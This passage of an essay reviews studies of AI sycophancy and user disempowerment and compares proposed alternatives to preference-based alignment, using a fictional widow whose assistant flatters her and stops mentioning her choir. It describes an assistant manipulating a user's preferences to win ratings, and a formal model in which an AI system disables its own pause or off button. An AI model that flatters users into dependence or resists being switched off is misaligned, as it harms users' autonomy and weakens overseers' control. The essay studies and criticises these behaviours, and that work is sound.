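*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one in which participants talked to a chatbot. In both, people rated sycophantic responses 9 percent higher in quality on average than the alternatives. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more.

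Other experiments suggest that people like flattery only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic responses. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell for sycophantic ones. The fall seemed somewhat milder in conversations about personal relationships.

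In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants talked to either an ordinary assistant or one with an objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic persona. The ordinary assistant got the highest average ratings for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the objective one. Participants also felt less respected by the objective assistant (3.66 on average) than by the strongly sycophantic one (4.47). The odds that a participant's confidence would fall were about five times as high with the objective assistant as with the ordinary one.

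These results conflict less than they appear to. People seem to dislike criticism and enjoy agreement, but they rate a chatbot lower when its flattery is obvious. If so, training on their ratings would produce a chatbot that agreed with people as much as it could without obviously flattering them. This is my inference, and none of these experiments trained a chatbot on the participants' ratings.

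The largest study of actual use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and two other institutions. They used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could disempower the user. They define this as leading someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

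The most common severe cases, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually Claude had agreed too readily with what the user already believed, sometimes that other people were persecuting them, rather than invented something itself. Potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

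Sharma and colleagues define empowerment so that even a prisoner can have it if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. The contented slave could meet this definition too. They also don't count deference as disempowering in itself. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though part of this was role-play. The study is therefore better evidence of how AI might shape people's beliefs and choices than of its power over them.

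Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions all got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

This is what we would expect if people like being agreed with or told what to do. But users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Someone in distress might also be grateful for any answer.

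When there were signs that a conversation had actually done harm, ratings fell in some cases but not others. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later said they regretted it, in words such as "it wasn't me". These conversations got far fewer thumbs up than average. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases had acted on them, the share of thumbs up was still above average. Most of these users, like influenced Bob, rated the conversation well and continued to hold the beliefs it had helped to produce.

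Developers no longer rely only on human ratings to train chatbots, and they don't usually train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of disempowering answers picked would have risen with sample size if the model favoured them and fallen if it disfavoured them, but it changed little. The model therefore did little to discourage these answers, though it didn't favour them the way users appeared to.

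## Alternatives to preferences as the aim of AI systems

If people approve of answers that disempower them, engineers may need an aim other than approval. Researchers have been slow to say what it should be. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample may slightly exaggerate this, because they collected papers that cited four well-known ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title. They also stopped at 2024, before most of the detailed alternatives were published.

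A fictional example helps to compare them. Edith, a retired widow, has moved to a new town and talks to an AI assistant every evening. It has learned from her ratings that she likes it to agree that her neighbours are cold and dislikes hearing about the choir she joined in her first month, so it agrees with her and no longer mentions the choir. A year later she has stopped going to choir, asks the assistant about nearly every decision, and gives it top ratings. She says she isn't lonely any more and wouldn't change anything. The company that runs the assistant could alter or withdraw it tomorrow. Real people can also become emotionally dependent on AI therapists and AI romantic partners, as Kanwal and Tran point out.

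### Interests, values and roles

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compared six things that an AI system could follow:

- instructions, taken literally
- intentions, or what the person means by the instructions
- revealed preferences, or what the person's behaviour suggests they want
- informed preferences, or what they would want if they were rational and knew the facts
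- interests, or what is objectively good for them
- values, or what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society sees it

An assistant that followed any of the first three would carry on as before, since Edith asks for these conversations, means it, and comes back every evening. Informed preferences might give a different result, because if she knew why the assistant had stopped mentioning the choir, she might want it to start again. But she might not care, and Gabriel points out that rational, well-informed people can still want things that harm them.

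An assistant that served Edith's interests would have a reason to bring up the choir whatever she said, because the goods on Gabriel's list include social relationships and autonomy as well as health and shelter. He thinks people disagree less about these goods than about what a fully rational person would want. But he doesn't recommend aligning AI with interests alone. Stealing might be in Edith's interest, but she isn't entitled to steal, and a system that affects many people needs some way to settle conflicts between them. He therefore prefers to align AI with moral principles, which can combine several of the six aims. One of his examples is Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else, though an assistant that followed only this principle wouldn't try to change how Edith spends her evenings.

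Somebody has to choose the principles that AI systems follow. Gabriel thinks designers need principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He doesn't think designers should look for the true moral theory and build it in.

He also suggests that engineers may find satisfaction a convenient aim because training a system to maximise its total reward resembles utilitarianism, which also aims to maximise a total. It is less obvious how to train a system to ensure that everyone has *enough* of something, as a theory of needs would require, or to respect rights that no amount of benefit can outweigh.

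Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow the norms of their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should negotiate its norms. A general-purpose assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. If a paid carer steered a client away from her friends because the client praised her for it, most of us would say the carer was doing her job badly. By the same standard, an assistant would fail in Edith's case, and we could conclude this without showing that Edith was secretly unhappy.

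This approach is weak because a role can itself be oppressive. Hill's Deferential Wife does everything her society expects of a good wife, and a slave owner might have had firm views about what made a good overseer. Negotiation is supposed to deal with this, since slaves would hardly agree to the overseer's norms, but a contented slave might. If his agreement doesn't count because he isn't free to refuse, the negotiation already requires freedom, and we can't use the resulting norms to explain why freedom matters.

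### The reasons behind a ranking

Edith's ratings show only that she ranks an evening with the assistant above an evening at choir. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that a ranking leaves out why someone prefers one thing to another. Someone who puts career before relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons, show how their values support one another, and separate values from addictions, passing fads and the effects of manipulation.

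Suppose Edith values connection because she likes relying on people and having them rely on her. A thick model could include that reason, and the assistant could then recognise that it gives her company but never relies on her. She would be missing something by her own standards, even though she hadn't noticed.

The "full stack" in the title refers to the institutions around an AI system. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a measure of engagement for a recommender system, a count of daily users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. Edith's dependence would count as a success at each level. So Edelman and colleagues want companies, markets and regulators to use thicker models too.

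They also use slavery as an example. If a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, a model containing only preferences shows a change of taste. A model containing reasons could show that people had come to accept norms based on universal dignity and could defend the change.

Edelman and colleagues say their proposal doesn't impose any one vision of flourishing, because it limits what can count as a value much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. The comparison is helpful but a bit generous, since deciding that an attachment is an addiction is more contentious than deciding that a sentence lacks a verb. Anyone who corrects preferences has to make such judgements too, and it is probably better to make them openly, as Edelman and colleagues recommend, than to hide them in a correction. But the contented slave could have excellent reasons for loving his garden and his friends.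 A thick model would record those reasons accurately and show nothing wrong unless he also valued something that having an owner violates.

### Flourishing by consent

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to aim directly at flourishing while remaining safe. On the research they cite, flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. They compare AI safety to psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied illness and only later studied what makes lives go well. They argue that most alignment research similarly tries to prevent harm, so a system can pass every safety test without doing its users much good.

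Edith would score high on life satisfaction and low on close relationships. A system that measured both would detect a problem that does not show up in her ratings.

Laukkonen and colleagues don't want an AI system to impose a standard on the user, which makes it harder to say what the system should do about the problem. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. People who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

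This works well if Edith tells the assistant in her first week that she wants to make friends and that it should keep encouraging her. If she tells it a year later to forget about that, it has to obey either the earlier Edith or the later one. Taking consent seriously seems to favour the later one, since she is the person now using it. But her year with the assistant may be the reason she changed her mind. Asking for consent before a system has had much influence would help, as would requiring that it never weaken the goals a user has authorised. These safeguards wouldn't help a user who already wants very little when they start using the system.

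### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran turn their standard for acceptable changes in preferences into five constraints. In their model, a system tries to improve a person's true well-being, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that satisfy the constraints. They give formulas for four of them. In Edith's case, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Constraint | What it requires | Edith after a year |
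|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Met, if she gave up the choir without much struggle |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she isn't too dissatisfied with what happened | Met, because she is content |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under some baseline | Depends on the baseline |
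| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow | Broken, if her neighbours are in fact friendly |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it protects her options | Little protection, because she is so consistent |

Three of the five constraints therefore protect her less because she is content. An assistant could reduce her inner conflict by talking her out of valuing friendship, since the formula measures only how much the layers disagree, regardless of which one changed. The constraint on factual errors would stop the assistant from telling her that friendly neighbours are cold, but it would not require the assistant to mention the choir.

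Bounded influence is the most promising constraint for a contented person because it doesn't depend on her approval. If gap(*t*) is the distance at time *t* between her expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline, the assistant must satisfy

Σ gap(*t*) ≤ *B* and gap(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*

Suppose the only preference that matters is the share of her free evenings Edith would like to spend with other people. Under the baseline it stays at 0.6, but with the assistant it falls by 0.05 a month, reaching 0.3 after six months. The monthly gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.30, which add up to 1.05. If *B* is 1, the assistant exceeds its limit in the sixth month. (Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change. As they write it, though, it limits how large the gap can be at any moment, so her preferences could shift suddenly as long as they didn't shift too far.)

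The result depends heavily on the baseline. If Edith would have given up on people anyway, out of loneliness, an assistant that let this happen would have a gap of zero, while one that coaxed her back to the choir would use up its budget. Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing a system against no intervention isn't enough when a person's existing preferences are on a harmful course, and suggest choosing a baseline to suit the context, such as a human tutor in education. For Edith it might be a good friend. That would probably give the right answer, but only because the designer has already decided how a good friend would influence her.

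### Capabilities and power

If preferences are hard to judge, one could look instead at what people are able to do, as Sen's capability approach does. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies this idea to an economy in which AI can do much of the cognitive work people are now paid for. Ruan worries that a system could become very good at satisfying wants it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow", in which case what people buy would be poor evidence of how well they live.

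Ruan defines the value of a product or policy as the difference it makes to the lasting capabilities of people and communities to flourish, taking account of who benefits and of ecological limits. Edith's subscription adds to the company's revenue and to national output, but on Ruan's theory it could still have negative value if it leaves her less able to make friends or run her own life than she would have been without it. Below certain critical thresholds, gains of one kind can't compensate for losses of another, so her pleasant evenings wouldn't make up for a severe loss of independence.

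This describes her situation well, but an engineer couldn't yet train a system on it. Ruan deliberately gives no equations, arguing that people should first decide whose flourishing counts, what to compare it with, and where the thresholds lie.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do give equations. They want an AI system to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of goals. The system never tries to find out which goals a person actually has. For each goal *g* that the person might have, it estimates *C*(*g*), the probability that they would attain it if they tried, reduced for any delay. The person's power, in bits, is

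*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals. Heitzig and Potham recommend setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Two doors that always open give 1 bit of power, while four doors that each open half the time give a sum of 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

By this formula, if the goals are to reach each of the five places behind Ruth's doors and we ignore delays, she starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of power. She has 1 bit after the caretaker locks three doors and still has 1 bit in year five. In year ten, when only the library is open, she has 0 bits. Unlike her score on the actual-preference theory, her power never recovers, because the formula doesn't include what she wants.

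To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives most weight to those who have least:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

This time the sum runs over people. With ξ set to 1, *P* is 1 if a slave and his owner have 2 bits each. If the owner has 4 bits and the slave has 0, *P* is about −0.09, although the total is still 4. Giving only the owner more power would never bring *P* back to 1. The system aims at a long-run version of *P*, which favours power that is steady and certain over time.

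Under this formula, Nora has less power than a woman whom nobody could stop, which is close to Pettit's verdict. The system doesn't use anyone's actual goals, so her husband's kindness doesn't count. It averages over all the goals he might have, and with some of them he would keep her at home. If he would do so in two cases out of ten, her chance of leaving counts as 0.8 and contributes 0.64 to the sum instead of 1.

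But for the AI system's own power, the calculation uses the policy the system will actually follow, so a system that could stop Nora from doing anything, but never would, doesn't lower her score. Heitzig and Potham partly make up for this by showing that the system would often have a reason to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In an earlier version of their proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they strengthened this reason by having the system assume that people expect the worst behavior it hasn't ruled out.

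Edith's case is awkward for the proposal. As her friendships lapse, she becomes less able to attain any goal that involves friends, and this lowers her power however content she is. But an assistant that pays her bills and writes her letters helps her attain many other goals for as long as it runs, so her total power could rise while she becomes more dependent. Heitzig and Potham say that discouraging dependence would require adding to the objective. One could make the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even acting to reduce people's power, which would give it a reason to keep them able to manage without it.

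They also analyse a simple model in which the system controls its own off switches. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would lose its help for good. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if the person's power depended too much on its help. Edith, who relies on her assistant for almost everything, might find that it had disabled her pause button.

The formula also counts every possible goal equally, so the slave with fifty pastimes has 5.6 bits of power, more than a free gardener with ten better options. But more options don't always mean more power on this measure. People make mistakes when choosing from long menus, so the system would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person chooses, or about six options when β and ζ are both 2.

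*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to language models. It uses a model's uncertainty to find the important decision points in a task and trains an assistant to help people reach them. The assistant can learn this without anyone rating its answers, which removes one incentive to flatter. But the method uses empowerment as a proxy for what the person wants (their reward function), whereas Heitzig and Potham make people's power itself the aim.

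### Who sets the standard

| Proposal | Who decides what counts | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel | People with different moral beliefs, by a fair process | A philosophical argument |
| Tan and colleagues | Everyone with a stake in the system's role | A research agenda |
| Edelman and colleagues | People and communities, within limits on what can be a value | A few early implementations, though they call the approach "still mostly theoretical" |
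| Laukkonen and colleagues | Users and communities, with many separate bodies overseeing | A research agenda |
| Kanwal and Tran | Designers, who choose the baseline and the limits | A mathematical sketch |
| Ruan | A legitimate procedure that institutions would have to set up | A conceptual framework |
| Heitzig and Potham | Designers, who choose the possible goals and the weights | Proofs and small worked models |
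| *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* | Designers, who choose the measure of empowerment | A training method for language models |

Most of this work is theoretical, so we know little about how any of these proposals would affect a real person in Edith's position.

A defender of preferences may think that a user who gives up her choir is better off without it. Perhaps it was dull, and as an adult she can decide how to spend her evenings. If her preferences change, she can tell the assistant and it will adjust. If the company had instead trained the assistant to promote the company's own account of a good life, she would have to persuade the company that it was wrong about her. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a single developer's idea of flourishing could reach more people than most governments rule. A developer or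 state that set such a standard would have much in common with the planners who decided what everyone else needed. Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, acknowledge this danger, so they want users to choose the goals and many independent bodies to oversee the systems.

This is a strong objection to any standard that people can't refuse. It is less convincing as a defence of aiming at preferences, because the company has power over Edith in that case too. The company decided to train the assistant on her ratings, which led it to stop mentioning the choir. Edith didn't choose that and doesn't know about it. She is free to revise her preferences, but the assistant she talks to every evening has learned to avoid the subject most likely to make her do so.

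A developer could reduce this power without deciding how Edith should live. It could tell her what the assistant has learned to avoid, let her change that, and make it easy for her to switch to a competitor's assistant and take all her records with her. A regulator could make sure it did. These measures would protect her under any of the standards, including her own preferences.

Suppose Edith has all these protections, understands them, and carries on as before. An assistant that offers only the guidance she consents to would leave her alone. On Ruan's theory she may still have lost valuable capabilities, and on Heitzig and Potham's measure she may still have lost power. A designer who has the assistant keep nudging her towards the choir has to believe that friends and independence are good for her whether she wants them or not, because the designer can't claim that she would want the nudging.
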